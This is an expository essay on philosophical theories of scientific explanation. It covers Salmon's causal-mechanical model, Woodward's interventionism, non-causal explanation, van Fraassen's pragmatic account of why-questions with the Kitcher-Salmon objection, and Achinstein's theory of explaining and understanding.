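Salmon traced disagreements like the one with Watkins to three conceptions of what explaining an event involves. On the modal conception, explaining an event means showing that it had to happen, given the laws and earlier circumstances. On the epistemic conception, it means showing that the event was to be expected, as in Hempel's theory. Salmon later widened this conception to include theories that treat an explanation as an answer to a why-question. On the ontic conception, which he favoured, it means showing how the event fits into the causal or lawful patterns in the world.

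In a world without chance, the choice of conception makes little difference. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a being that knows all the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe at one moment. Any event that fits the laws would be necessary, and this being would fully expect it.

The conceptions differ on whether physicists can explain the decay of a uranium-238 nucleus. Such nuclei last 6.5 billion years on average, so the chance that a particular one will emit an alpha particle in the next minute is almost zero. Suppose that one does. It didn't have to, and nobody could have expected it to. But Peter Railton, who shared Salmon's ontic conception, thought physicists could still explain the decay. They derive its tiny probability from quantum theory, in which a particle can "tunnel" through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb over. Then they add that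 this nucleus did decay. They can't use that fact as a premise in the derivation, because the explanation would then be circular.

Railton concluded that Hempel's idea of expecting events on the basis of laws combined two separate things, because laws govern the decay but give no reason to expect it. Railton based explanation on laws, whereas Hempel had chosen expectation. Salmon noticed that Hempel had described explanation both ways in the same essay. Near the beginning, Hempel says an explanation shows that an event "was to be expected", but at the end he says it shows how phenomena "fit into a nomic nexus", a network of laws.

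Some philosophers take the ontic conception further and treat explanations as things or structures in the world, not as representations of them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, 2023). Taken literally, this makes it hard to say what an incorrect explanation is. A blown fuse is neither true nor false. If someone blames a blackout on a blown fuse, but the fuses are fine and a fallen tree caused it, then on the literal view there is no incorrect explanation, because there is no blown fuse. It is easier to hold that explanations are statements, and that the structures they describe make them correct.

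### Why probabilities are not enough

Patterns of probability don't show which events cause which. Suppose that when the air pressure drops, barometers usually fall and storms usually follow, so a falling barometer is relevant to the probability of a storm. But once we know the pressure has dropped, the reading makes no further difference to that probability. Philosophers say that the pressure "screens off" the reading from the storm.

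We would expect these relations if the drop in pressure causes both the falling reading and the storm, but also if the falling reading caused the drop in pressure, which then caused the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on the standard assumption linking causes to probabilities, a common cause and a chain of causes yield the same relations of statistical relevance. Knowing that the pressure drops first would rule out the chain, but that is a fact about timing, not statistical relevance.

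Salmon hoped to define causal relations in terms of statistical ones, but gave up. In 1971 he asked what more one could want from an explanation than a full list of relevant factors and their probabilities. In *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, Salmon (1978) conceded that the list might not provide "much of anything in the way of an explanation".

Salmon used the case of soldiers who watched a nuclear test, code-named Smokey, from close range in 1957. Eight of the 2,235 soldiers later developed leukaemia, which was more than normal but still well under 1 per cent. On Hempel's model, these cases have no explanation because the probability is so low. On Salmon's new view, we start from the fact that being near the blast is relevant to leukaemia, then explain why. Radiation travels from the bomb to the soldiers and changes cells in their bodies, making them more susceptible to the disease. The statistics are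 evidence that something like this happened, but the radiation explains the leukaemia.

### Marks and collisions

To turn this into a theory, Salmon had to say what makes something like the radiation a causal process. He borrowed a test from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. If a car scrapes a stone wall, the car still has the scrape miles down the road. The car's shadow changes shape as it passes over the wall, but regains its old shape straight afterwards. Salmon called the car a causal process because it can transmit a mark, which is a local change that persists without anything renewing it. He called the shadow a pseudo-process because it can't.

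Salmon didn't want transmission to be a hidden power, because the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume had argued that nobody ever observes such powers. On Salmon's account, a car transmits a scrape from one place to another simply by having the scrape at each point along the way, without further collisions to renew it.

A causal interaction occurs when two processes meet and both remain changed afterward, as when two cars collide and dent each other. Two beams of light that cross and continue unchanged have not interacted.

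In Salmon's causal-mechanical model, published in 1984, we explain an event by tracing the causal processes and interactions that led to it and those that make it up. The standard example is the collision of two billiard balls. Each rolling ball is a causal process because, if scratched, it would carry the scratch along with it, and the collision is an interaction. Salmon distrusted claims like this one, about what would happen in cases that haven't occurred. He kept it, with regret, because he thought anyone could test it by scratching a ball.

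The billiard balls also show what the model lacks. Suppose that a ball moving at 2 metres a second hits an identical ball at rest head-on, and no energy is lost. Let v₁ and v₂ be the speeds of the first and second balls after the collision. Because the masses are equal, they cancel out, and the conservation of momentum and energy gives

v₁ + v₂ = 2 and v₁² + v₂² = 4.

The only solution in which the second ball moves is v₁ = 0 and v₂ = 2, so the first ball stops and the second rolls away at 2 metres a second. Speed and mass explain this result. But the cue has also left chalk on the first ball, which carries the chalk just as it carries its momentum. Christopher Hitchcock argued in 1995 that nothing in Salmon's model picks out the momentum as relevant and the chalk as irrelevant. The same problem arises with John Jones, Salmon's own example against Hempel. Many causal processes occur as his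 pills dissolve and enter his bloodstream, but none of them explains why he isn't pregnant.

In 1994 Salmon tried defining causal processes by the conserved quantities they carry, such as momentum and electric charge, to avoid relying on claims about what would happen if things were different. But a billiard ball can carry charge and spin as well as forward momentum, and the definition doesn't determine which of these is relevant to its later motion. In 1997 he accepted that processes alone don't determine relevance, and proposed combining them with the statistical relations he had started from. This rules out the chalk as irrelevant, because it makes no difference to the probability of any later speed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that the combination will work in general, because different causal claims can fit the same statistics, and Salmon gave no reason to think that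 tracing processes will always decide between them.

Some causes don't seem to involve a connecting process. In Newton's theory, the sun pulls on the Earth across empty space. A plant can die because nobody watered it, even though no process runs from the missing watering to the plant's death.

Large systems raise another problem. A mole of gas contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules, and no physicist can trace them all. Even a complete record of their paths would omit the important fact that a vast number of other paths would have led to the same pressure. Railton answered the practical problem by distinguishing the ideal explanatory text, which sets out everything relevant to an event at every level of detail, from the explanatory information that people actually give each other. A physicist who explains the pressure of a gas needs to supply only part of the text, and which part she chooses depends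 on what her audience wants to know.

### Changing one thing to see what happens

James Woodward's interventionist theory, from 2003, makes relevance central. On this theory, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention on C is a change to C that can affect E only through C. Doctors who give penicillin to their healthiest patients aren't intervening in this sense, because good health may speed recovery by itself. They come much closer to intervening if they toss a coin to decide who gets the drug.

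This distinguishes the two causal structures that probabilities couldn't separate. If falling readings caused low pressure, and low pressure caused storms, then pushing a barometer's needle down by hand would make storms more likely. It doesn't, so the reading and the storm have a common cause.

For Woodward, a causal explanation needs a generalisation that relates E to C and holds under at least some interventions. It also needs the actual value of C, which together with the generalisation implies the actual value of E. This is close to Hempel's account, but Woodward also requires the generalisation to show how E would have been different if C had been different. He calls this answering a "what-if-things-had-been-different question". For example, the second billiard ball would have rolled away at 3 metres a second if the first had been moving at 3, but the second ball would still have rolled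 away at 2 if someone had wiped off the chalk.

The 12-metre flagpole casts a 16-metre shadow when the sun is at an angle whose tangent is 0.75. If someone saws 3 metres off the pole, the equation s = h / tan θ correctly gives a new shadow length of 9 / 0.75 = 12 metres. Suppose instead that someone builds a wall across the shadow, 8 metres from the pole, so that only 8 metres of shadow remain on the ground. The sun hasn't moved, so the reversed equation h = s × tan θ gives a height of 8 × 0.75 = 6 metres, but the pole is still 12 metres high. The reversed equation reliably gives the height as long as nobody interferes with the shadow. The shadow doesn't explain the height because the equation gives the wrong answer about what would happen if someone did interfere.

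Unlike Kitcher's solution, the causal one doesn't depend on the fact that some things have no shadow. It also covers the planets, where unification gave no reason to prefer one direction of explanation. Pushing Mars off course today would change where it is next year, but pushing it next year would make no difference to where it is now.

Two doubts remain about the definition. The angle of the sun helps to explain the shadow, yet nobody can move the sun, so "possible" has to mean more than what people can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a delicate question. The definition is also circular in a way, since an intervention is itself a cause, and Hempel would not have accepted such a definition. But people can still use the theory. For example, doctors can know that a coin toss decided who got the penicillin before they know whether penicillin works.

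### How far a generalisation holds

A generalisation is invariant under an intervention if it still holds when someone makes that change. Hooke's law, that the force a spring exerts is proportional to how far it is stretched, is invariant under small stretches but fails if the spring is stretched so far that it breaks. Newton's law of gravitation is invariant under a much wider range of changes to masses and distances, though it too fails where the effects of general relativity become important.

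Invariance therefore comes in degrees, and Woodward requires only generalisations that hold under some interventions, not laws. This helps with several of Hempel's problems. "If you knock a table hard enough, the ink will spill" has exceptions, but it can still explain a ruined carpet, because it is roughly right about what would have happened if the knee had missed the table. Biologists can use Mendel's law of segregation in explanations without first deciding whether it is a law. The generalisation about the bald school board doesn't explain why any member is bald, because appointing a man to the board would not make him bald.

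Woodward's theory also gives a reason to consider one explanation deeper than another. Galileo's law gives the speed of a body falling near the ground. Newton's theory gives that speed too, and also shows how it would differ if the Earth were heavier or the body much higher up. Covering more cases does not by itself make an explanation deeper. The conjunction of Galileo's law and Boyle's law applies to more things than Boyle's law does, but it gives no further information about what the pressure of a gas depends on. Friedman had tried to deal with such conjunctions by counting independent laws, which Woodward's theory doesn't need to do.

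Critics ask what makes claims about interventions true. Some want a metaphysical answer, such as that objects have causal powers. Woodward thinks an ordinary scientific answer is enough. For example, the theory of gravity explains why a bottle would fall if someone dropped it. A theory of explanation can reasonably stop there, though this will disappoint anyone who hoped to do without claims about interventions altogether.

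Another criticism is that more detailed explanations always answer more what-if questions, so the theory seems to favour the most detailed explanation in every case. That preference would fit medicine poorly. Smoking exposes people to many carcinogens, each of which accounts for only some cases of lung cancer. A doctor who cites smoking identifies something that makes a difference to most cases and that patients can change.

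### Explanations without causes

A mother has 23 strawberries and can't divide them evenly among her three children without cutting any. Marc Lange explains this by the fact that 23 is not divisible by 3. No method of handing out the strawberries would have worked, wherever they came from. Lange concludes that the explanation is mathematical, not causal.

The mother's picking the strawberries, which a defender of causal theories might cite as a cause, explains why she has 23 but not why she can't share 23 equally among three. Michael Strevens holds that all explanations of this general sort are in some way causal, and argues that even those that seem non-causal work by conveying causal information. Perhaps the arithmetic conveys that none of the causal details made a difference. If so, "causal explanation" now includes explanations that consist in setting the causes aside.

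The example passes Woodward's what-if test. With one more strawberry, the mother could have given each child eight. But adding a strawberry doesn't *cause* 24 to be divisible by 3, and no experiment could change the fact that it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward discussed cases like this in 2018 as a kind of non-causal explanation, in which someone could intervene on the explaining factor but the outcome depends on it mathematically. So causal and non-causal explanations may both answer what-if questions.

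Physics may supply further examples. By the Pauli exclusion principle, no two electrons in an atom can be in the same quantum state, which explains why they don't all occupy the state with the lowest energy. Railton called this a structural explanation and denied that it was really a causal one. Salmon had held that structural laws explain things only when the laws themselves have a causal explanation, as the gas laws do in the motion of molecules. He still thought that many of Railton's examples might turn out to be causal, but admitted that he was "far from confident" that all of them would.

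Letting non-causal laws explain things risks counting deductions that run in the wrong direction as explanations. In Salmon's example, someone blows up an air mattress, and we use the ideal gas law to deduce how much air is inside from the mattress's volume, pressure and temperature. But the pressure doesn't explain why that much air went in, any more than a shadow explains the height of a pole. The strawberry explanation has a direction too. We can infer from the mother's failure that the number of strawberries isn't a multiple of three, but her failure doesn't explain why she has that many. If Lange is right that no cause is involved, causation can't give this explanation its direction, and a theory that covers it must account for the direction in some other way.

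Achinstein doesn't make causes part of what an explanation is, and in 1984 he argued for a non-causal type of explanation. He allows that an inquiry may call for a cause, but treats this as only one of the possible "instructions", his term for rules that an answer must follow to suit the inquiry.

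## Explanation as an answer to a why-question

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions. He uses the example of blood circulation to show that people can use the same words to ask for different kinds of reason. Someone who asks why blood circulates may want to know the cause, which is that the heart pumps it through the arteries, or the function, which is to carry oxygen to the tissues. Both answers are true, but each would disappoint someone who wanted the other.

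The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger had begun work on such a theory in the 1960s. One of his examples was why the name "Grünbaum" has an umlaut. His answer cites a rule with its exceptions: no English word has an umlaut unless it comes from a language that spells it with one, and "Grünbaum" comes from German. Van Fraassen thinks Bromberger needed this special kind of rule only because he overlooked an unspoken "rather than" in the question. The questioner wants to know why this word has an umlaut rather than no umlaut, as is usual in English.

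Bromberger denied that every explanation answers a why-question. Some explain how something could have happened. Salmon gives the example of an airliner that flipped onto its back while taking off from Denver in a snowstorm. Turbulence from another plane or ice on one wing could have flipped it. Either is a good answer to "How could it have flipped over?", even though nobody yet knew why it did. Hempel thought such questions were really why-questions from people who had believed the event impossible or very unlikely. Van Fraassen needs some way to translate these questions into why-questions. Salmon once accepted such a translation but came to doubt that it works.

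### Topic, contrast class and relevance relation

Suppose an engineer at a power station asks, "Why is this conductor warped?" The topic of her question is the proposition that the conductor is warped. The contrast class is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. She may be asking why this conductor is warped rather than the one beside it, or why it warped rather than keeping its shape.

The relevance relation is the kind of link to the topic that she is asking about. If she wants the events that led up to the warping, someone can tell her about a faulty switch and a short circuit. If she already knows about the short circuit, she may want the standing conditions that allowed it to bend a metal bar. *The Scientific Image* (1980), the book in which van Fraassen sets out his theory, includes the calculation. The bar is 2 metres long, the current briefly reached a million amperes, and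 the vertical part of the Earth's magnetic field is about 0.00005 tesla, so the sideways force on the bar was

0.00005 × 2 × 1,000,000 = 100 newtons.

That is about twenty times the weight of the half-kilogram bar. The engineer might also think, perhaps wrongly, that somebody bent the bar on purpose, and want to know what the bend is for.

Van Fraassen identifies a why-question with these three things, the topic P, the contrast class X and the relevance relation R. An answer has the form "P in contrast to the rest of X because A", and it makes four claims:

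- P is true.
- No other member of X is true.
- A is true.
- A bears the relation R to P and X.

The word "because" contributes only the last of these. Suppose a milkman's clatter woke a man at seven and he got up. If you ask him what led to his getting up, he can say "because the milkman woke me". If you ask for his motive, the facts are the same, but the clatter isn't a motive, so he will say that he had no particular reason and got up from habit.

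Van Fraassen counts a reply as a direct answer only if A is relevant. Relevance therefore determines whether a reply is an explanation, and the other three claims determine whether it is correct. This improves on Hempel's theory, which allowed incorrect explanations only as "potential" ones.

People sometimes reject a why-question instead of answering it, and van Fraassen wanted to account for this too. Let K be the theories and facts that the people in the conversation accept. A question arises for them if K implies that P is true and the alternatives are false, and doesn't rule out a true answer. As Salmon points out, "Why was Jimmy Hoffa murdered?" doesn't arise for someone who knows only that Hoffa, the American union leader, disappeared.

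### One disease, three contrasts

The effect of the contrast class is easiest to see when someone asks why John has paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and that few of them do.

If the questioner means "Why John rather than his brothers?" and the brothers never had syphilis, then "Because he had syphilis" is the right answer. It is true and medically relevant, and it singles out John as the only one of them who could have developed paresis.

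Now suppose the questioner is comparing John with a friend who also had syphilis but received treatment in time. Having syphilis no longer distinguishes John from his friend, so the right answer is that John's syphilis went untreated.

Finally, suppose the contrast is with all the other people who had untreated syphilis and stayed well. Neither answer helps, because both are true of everyone in the comparison. Medical researchers know of no other answer, although they may hope to find one.

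The topic and the kind of reason the questioner wants stay the same throughout, and only the comparison changes. That change settles much of the disagreement between Scriven, who said syphilis explains paresis, and Hempel, who said it doesn't. Scriven is right if the comparison is with the brothers, and Hempel is right if it is with other untreated patients.

Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, says the question comparing the patient with other untreated patients doesn't arise, because medicine implies it has no answer. But if medicine is merely incomplete, the background knowledge K doesn't imply this, so by van Fraassen's definition the question arises and nobody can answer it yet. A better example of a question to reject is why a uranium atom decayed at one moment rather than another, because physicists who think quantum theory is complete believe this question has no answer.

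### Three tests for an answer

Van Fraassen evaluates an answer in three ways, though he says he has less confidence in this part of his theory.

He first asks how probable A is given K. If K implies that A is false, he rules out the answer.

He then asks how far A favours the topic over the alternatives, relative to only part of K. Someone who asks why Carl recovered quickly from his infection already knows that he did, so relative to all of K the probability is 1 and no answer can raise it. Relative to the part of K that leaves this out, Carl's chance of a quick recovery was 55 per cent before the questioner learned which group of patients he belonged to, and 20 per cent afterwards. Membership in that group therefore favours a slow recovery and explains a quick one badly, although Salmon's statistical-relevance model had accepted it as an explanation.

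An answer can favour the topic even while making it less probable. Van Fraassen shows this with an abstract example, but a raffle also illustrates it. Suppose Ruth has won a raffle that 1,000 people entered. We know that ten entrants, including Ruth, are friends of the organiser, and we give each friend a 9.9 per cent chance of winning and divide the remaining 1 per cent among the other 990. Then we learn that the draw was fair and that Ruth had 99 tickets while everyone else had one. Her chance was 99 in 1,098, or about 9 per cent, which is lower than we had thought. But we had also thought that nine other people were as likely to win as she was, and now we know that she was 99 times as likely to win as anyone else. That is a good answer to "Why Ruth rather than one of the others?"

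The remaining test compares A with other possible answers. Another answer may be more probable, favour the topic more strongly, or make A irrelevant. For example, a certain university admitted women at a lower rate than men because women tended to apply to the departments that admitted fewer people. Within each department, men and women were admitted at about the same rate. If we ask why Janet didn't get in, "She applied to history" is a better answer than "She is a woman" because it screens off the second answer, meaning that once we know she applied to history, her sex makes no further difference to her chances.

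Van Fraassen gives no formula for combining the tests, and he doubts that one would be worth having. He also admits that he can say little about which part of K to use, and says that context determines this choice too. Salmon replies that this is the old problem behind Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity, and that calling it contextual doesn't solve it.

### The tower and the shadow

Van Fraassen also wanted to account for cases like the flagpole, where theory connects two facts but only one seems to explain the other. He proposed that the asymmetry comes from the relevance relation. People who ask about a pole's height usually want to know about the events that led to it, and its shadow isn't one of them. If he is right, a change of context should sometimes reverse the asymmetry, and he tells a story in which he thinks it does.

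The narrator is having tea on the terrace of an old French nobleman, the Chevalier, when the shadow of a tower moves toward them. He asks why the shadow has to be so long. The Chevalier explains that he built the tower in 1930 to mark the place where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette. He made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 years old that year. The height of the tower, the position of the sun and the laws of optics determine the length of the shadow.

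That night a housemaid tells the narrator a different story. The tower marks the spot where the Chevalier killed a maid he had loved. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high. Van Fraassen suggests that in this context the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower.

Salmon and others objected that the Chevalier's desire for a shadow of that length explains the tower's height, rather than the shadow itself. Woodward's test supports them, since cutting the shadow short with a wall would not have made the tower any lower, whereas the Chevalier would have built a lower tower if he had wanted a shorter shadow. They can also easily explain why the maid's answer sounds right, since people often explain a thing by its purpose, as when they say that blood circulates to bring oxygen to the tissues.

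So the story shows that a good answer to "Why is the tower so high?" can mention the tower's shadow, but not that the asymmetry in the flagpole case depends on anyone's interests. If nobody built a flagpole for its shadow, the shadow doesn't explain the flagpole's height, whatever the questioner wants to know. Cani, who defends van Fraassen, concedes that van Fraassen didn't solve the problem in the form that troubled Hempel and says that van Fraassen reinterpreted it.

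### Does anything explain anything?

In 1987 Kitcher and Salmon published a more general objection in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*. It runs as follows:

1. On van Fraassen's theory, A answers the question "Why P rather than the rest of X?" correctly if P and A are true, the alternatives to P are false, and A bears the relation R to P and X.
2. His formal definitions place no limit on what R can be.
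3. In logic, a relation is just a set of ordered pairs. For any truths A and P, we can therefore define a relation that holds between A and the pair of P and X, and between nothing else.
4. If we choose that relation as R, A is a correct answer to the question, and the only one.
5. So any truth can explain any other truth.

For example, let P be that salt dissolves in water, let X contain P and its denial, and let A be that Paris is in France. With a suitable R, the fact that Paris is in France counts as explaining why salt dissolves in water.

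Nobody would ask that question, so Kitcher and Salmon added one that people might ask. Why did John F. Kennedy die on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, or not in 1963 at all? Here R is astral influence, and A describes the positions of the sun, moon, planets and stars at Kennedy's birth. Salmon argues that this answer passes all three tests. Astronomical records make A practically certain. An ingenious astrologer can derive the date of death from it. And according to astrology, no other fact favours that date more strongly or makes the stars irrelevant.

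Inferring the date of death from the records requires an astrological theory, which most people's K doesn't contain, so for them A doesn't favour 22 November over any other day. For a sincere believer in astrology it does, but Salmon thinks a theory of scientific explanation should exclude the answer for the believer too.

Kitcher and Salmon conclude that van Fraassen faces a dilemma. If he leaves R unrestricted, anything can count as an explanation. If he restricts it to relations that really are explanatory, he has to admit that theories can have an objective merit besides fitting the observable facts, which he denies. In their view, he has given a good account of the pragmatics of explanation but has not shown that explanation is entirely pragmatic.

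### The reply in *Midwest Studies*

In *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (*Midwest Studies in Philosophy*, 1993), Lloyd and Anderson build on work by Alan Richardson to reply that Kitcher and Salmon misread van Fraassen's theory. Van Fraassen had written that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". So accepted science first limits the candidate factors, and the questioner's interests then select among them. Since accepted science doesn't include astrology, van Fraassen would reject the question about Kennedy, just as Kitcher and Salmon do. Lloyd and Anderson argue that it is therefore a mistake to ask how well the astrological answer does on his tests.

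They illustrate the limit with an example. In a group of research subjects, only one has developed lung cancer, and Bill asks what in her smoking history explains this. Jane accepts a medical theory on which smoking matters, and answers that the subject smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick says that smoking is irrelevant. If he got this from a tarot reader, he has no right to reject the question and can say at most that he doesn't know the answer. If he has good grounds for a rival scientific theory on which smoking is irrelevant, he may reject the question.

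A realist will object that one of the two theories is wrong, and that smoking either explains the cancer or doesn't. Lloyd and Anderson answer that people can find out which factors are objectively relevant only through the theories they have reason to accept. Salmon had hoped that Railton's ideal explanatory text would supply the missing objectivity, but nobody can consult such a text independently of current science. Lloyd and Anderson conclude that adding one would not change which questions scientists reject, which explanations they give, or how they evaluate those explanations.

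This is a good answer to the charge that van Fraassen allows anything to explain anything, because the limit he stated excludes both astral influence and the artificial relation between Paris and salt. But Salmon himself quoted the sentence about scientific relevance. He objected, correctly, that the formal theory doesn't contain the limit. Defenders have to add it to the theory and then say what it means.

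"Scientifically relevant" can be read in two ways. On the weaker reading, a factor is relevant if an accepted theory connects it with the topic. A barometer reading is then relevant to a storm, and a shadow to the height of a flagpole, so the limit excludes astrology but not the standard counterexamples to Hempel. On the stronger reading, the theory must describe the topic as *depending* on the factor. This excludes the counterexamples too, but then the dependence explains the asymmetry, rather than the questioner's interests.

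Woodward defines dependence by what would have happened if someone had intervened. Van Fraassen had earlier argued against relying on such claims, because their truth varies with what the speaker holds fixed. Someone thinking of a fuse that runs to a barrel of gunpowder says, "If Tom lit that fuse, there would be an explosion." Someone thinking of Tom's caution says there would be none, because Tom would disconnect the fuse first. Both can be right, but Woodward's definition of an intervention removes much of this freedom. An intervention must affect the explosion only through the lighting of the fuse, which rules out disconnecting the fuse as well.

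The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the reply to Kitcher and Salmon as plausible but says it leaves van Fraassen with a rather deflationary theory, on which a scientific explanation is whatever uses accepted science and a kind of relevance that scientists approve of. Such a theory gives little help when scientists agree that a model is true but disagree about whether it explains something. Van Fraassen's defenders can say that no more ambitious theory is possible, but that is true only if theories like Woodward's fail.

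### Why an empiricist wants this theory

Van Fraassen resisted any special explanatory relation between theories and facts because he is a constructive empiricist. He thinks science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, or correct about everything observable. On this view, someone who accepts atomic theory must believe that it gets the observable facts right, but may remain agnostic about whether atoms exist. Many realists reply that atomic theory also *explains* those facts, and that this is a further reason to think it true.

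His theory of why-questions is meant to block that reply. Someone who explains a rise in oil prices gives the same information about supplies, producers and consumption that they would give if asked to describe the oil market. The information becomes an explanation because it answers a particular question. If the questioner's interests supply what explanation adds to description, that addition can't be evidence about the world. People have a reason to use a theory that answers the questions they care about most, but they can't count those answers as grounds for believing it.

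He also points out that people say Newton explained the tides while admitting that Newton's theory is false. Physicists don't always want an explanation when they could have one. Quantum theory predicts correlations between distant particles without giving a mechanism for them. Physicists have been interested in rival theories that supply a mechanism and make different predictions, but he finds none who insist on adding a mechanism that would change no predictions.

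These examples show that scientists can value explanation without treating it as an overriding aim. They don't show that explanatory success is never evidence of truth, a claim that matters for inference to the best explanation. The fact that interests determine the question doesn't settle the matter either. A detective's interests determine whether she asks who killed a man or how the killer got in, but not who killed him. Cani similarly says that one can accept van Fraassen's account of questions and still take the answers as claims about unobservable things, as Rutherford took his explanation of alpha-particle scattering by the structure of the atom. To reach his conclusion, van Fraassen also needs the premise that relevance consists only in what accepted theories describe and questioners care about, which Kitcher and Salmon reject.

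## Achinstein's account of the act of explaining

Achinstein starts with the people who give explanations. Van Fraassen had paid little attention to these people in his analysis of why-questions and what counts as an answer to them. Achinstein analyses the sentence "S explains q by uttering u", where S is a speaker and u is whatever S says or writes. The small q stands for the indirect form of a question Q. If Q is "Why do the tides occur?", q is "why the tides occur".

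### Three conditions

Provided that Q is a suitable kind of question, S explains q by uttering u if and only if:

- S utters u with the intention of making q understandable.
- S believes that u expresses a correct answer to Q.
- S intends to make q understandable by producing the knowledge that this answer is correct.

All of this concerns the speaker's state of mind. The answer doesn't have to be correct, and nobody has to be listening. In 1632 Galileo argued that the Earth's own motions make the seas slosh back and forth, and he criticised Kepler for giving the Moon a role. He was wrong, but he believed his answer and wanted his readers to understand the tides, so on Achinstein's account he explained why the tides occur, though incorrectly. Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *From Philosophy to Interfaces*, summarise the theory as requiring the speaker to provide a correct answer, which, taken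 strictly, would mean that Galileo never explained the tides.

The core of Achinstein's definition is the intention to make something understandable. *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge* (Grimm, 2006) quotes his shorter version, "uttering something with the intention of rendering q understandable". This requirement excludes people who say the right words for some other purpose. When an actor playing an astronomer says on stage that the Moon raises the tides, her character is explaining the tides to another character, but the actor is only saying her lines.

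The belief condition excludes liars and people who are guessing. A plumber who blames old pipes for a leak he knows he caused is pretending to explain it. A detective who says "Perhaps the brother did it" is suggesting an explanation of the death but hasn't yet explained it.

The condition about knowledge excludes odder cases. Suppose a physics teacher answers a pupil's question correctly, but in language he knows is too technical for her to follow. He hopes she will be annoyed enough to go to the library and work out an answer herself. He believes what he says, and he says it so that she will come to understand. But he doesn't expect her to understand by learning that *his* answer is correct, so he is provoking her to find an explanation rather than giving her one.

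These conditions overlap. Garzón Rodríguez, in *Peter Achinstein y el carácter pragmático de la explicación*, states the definition without a separate belief condition, and this makes little difference. Nobody can know that a false answer is correct, so a speaker who thinks an answer is false can't sensibly intend anyone to know that it is correct. This excludes the plumber even without the belief condition. It may not exclude someone who guesses, hoping that the guess is right and that the listeners will check it, so the belief condition isn't entirely redundant.

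### Understanding as knowing an answer

The definition would not be much use if "understandable" just meant "explained". Achinstein therefore defines understanding separately, in terms of knowledge. A person understands q if and only if there is a proposition p such that

- p is a complete content-giving proposition with respect to Q, and
- the person knows of p that it is a correct answer to Q.

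A content-giving proposition identifies the reason, cause, purpose or meaning in question. "The cause of the tides is that the Moon's gravity pulls on the seas" is an example. "The cause of the tides is something that Galileo got wrong" is also true and about the cause, but it isn't content-giving because it doesn't identify the cause. An answer is "complete" in the narrow sense that it spells out what it is an answer to, so "The Moon's gravity" is only a fragment. A complete answer doesn't have to be long or thorough.

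A content-question is one that has an answer of this kind. "Why do the tides occur?" is a content-question, but "Is Concord the capital of New Hampshire?" isn't, because "Yes, it is" doesn't give the content of a reason, a cause or anything similar. The example comes from Achinstein's earlier book, *Law and Explanation*, where he distinguishes knowing whether Concord is the capital from understanding. Mellor (1974) criticized much of the book in a review, but agreed about Concord. It would be strange to say that someone *understands* whether Concord is the capital, or to ask someone to explain whether it is.

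The phrase "knows of p" is also important, because to understand, a person must know of a particular answer that it is correct. Suppose Lena owns a reliable book on oceanography that she has never opened. She knows that whatever it gives on page 40 as the cause of the tides is correct, but she doesn't understand why the tides occur, because she doesn't know which cause the book gives.

Because understanding requires a correct answer, Galileo explained the tides without understanding why they occur, and his readers could not have gained that understanding from him. Grimm lists Achinstein among the many philosophers of science who regard understanding as a kind of knowledge. Another is Peter Lipton, who equated understanding with knowledge of causes and denied that it was "some sort of super-knowledge". Achinstein's version is broader than Lipton's, because a person can know what a word means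 or what a valve is for without knowing the cause of anything.

One objection is that a person can have the knowledge Achinstein requires and still lack understanding. Gaszczyk, in *Helping others to understand*, points out that someone could collect a hundred true propositions about evolution without understanding it, because understanding requires a grasp of how they fit together. That example concerns understanding a whole subject, whereas Achinstein is defining what it is to understand why something is so, or what something means. But the objection also applies to single answers. A ten-year-old whose teacher has told her that the Moon's gravity causes the tides knows that answer to be correct, yet she has no idea why there are usually two high tides a day when the Moon passes overhead only once. She doesn't seem to really understand why the tides occur.

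### Instructions

Achinstein deals with cases like the ten-year-old's by making understanding relative to instructions, the rules for a given inquiry. Someone understands q relative to a set of instructions if the answer they know to be correct also satisfies those instructions. The ten-year-old understands why the tides occur relative to the instruction "State a cause", but not relative to "State a cause in enough detail to show why there are two high tides a day".

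An answer that satisfies the stricter instruction goes roughly as follows. The Moon's pull weakens with distance, so it is about 3 per cent stronger on the side of the Earth facing the Moon than at the Earth's centre, and about 3 per cent weaker on the far side. The Moon therefore draws the near water away from the Earth, and the Earth away from the far water, which leaves a bulge on each side. As the Earth turns, most coasts pass through both bulges in a little under 25 hours. Both this answer and the child's correctly answer the question "Why do the tides occur?", and the child could learn the longer one without giving up anything she already believes.

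Instructions can also restrict what sort of thing an answer mentions. Sintonen argues in *Explanation* that the "why" in "Why did the radiator of my car crack?" doesn't determine which causes or reasons count, because that depends on what the questioner already knows and wants. For a mechanic, the instruction might be "State a physical cause". "The radiator cracked because the water in it froze and expanded" satisfies this instruction, but "The radiator cracked because its owner was careless" doesn't, although it may be true and may be what the owner's insurers want to know.

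So far, instructions resemble van Fraassen's relevance relation, which also distinguishes kinds of reason. But they can also cover other things, such as how precise an answer should be or whether it may use mathematics. They also help account for answers that are correct but useless to the person who asked. Sintonen's example is the question "Who authorized the arms deal?" The reply "The head of the National Security Council" may be correct, but someone who doesn't know who that is will have to ask another question. The reply follows the instruction "Give the person's office" but not "Identify the person by name".

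In *Law and Explanation*, Achinstein had tried to build such demands into understanding itself. According to Mellor, that book treated understanding something as knowing answers that are more correct, accurate, deep, complete and unifying. Mellor objected that these notions need explaining as much as explanation does. The later definition has no such list, and how deep an answer has to be now depends on the instructions. As a result, a person can understand why the tides occur only relative to a set of instructions, and may understand it relative to one set but not another. That seems right for the ten-year-old, and people do say that a child understands something "at her level".

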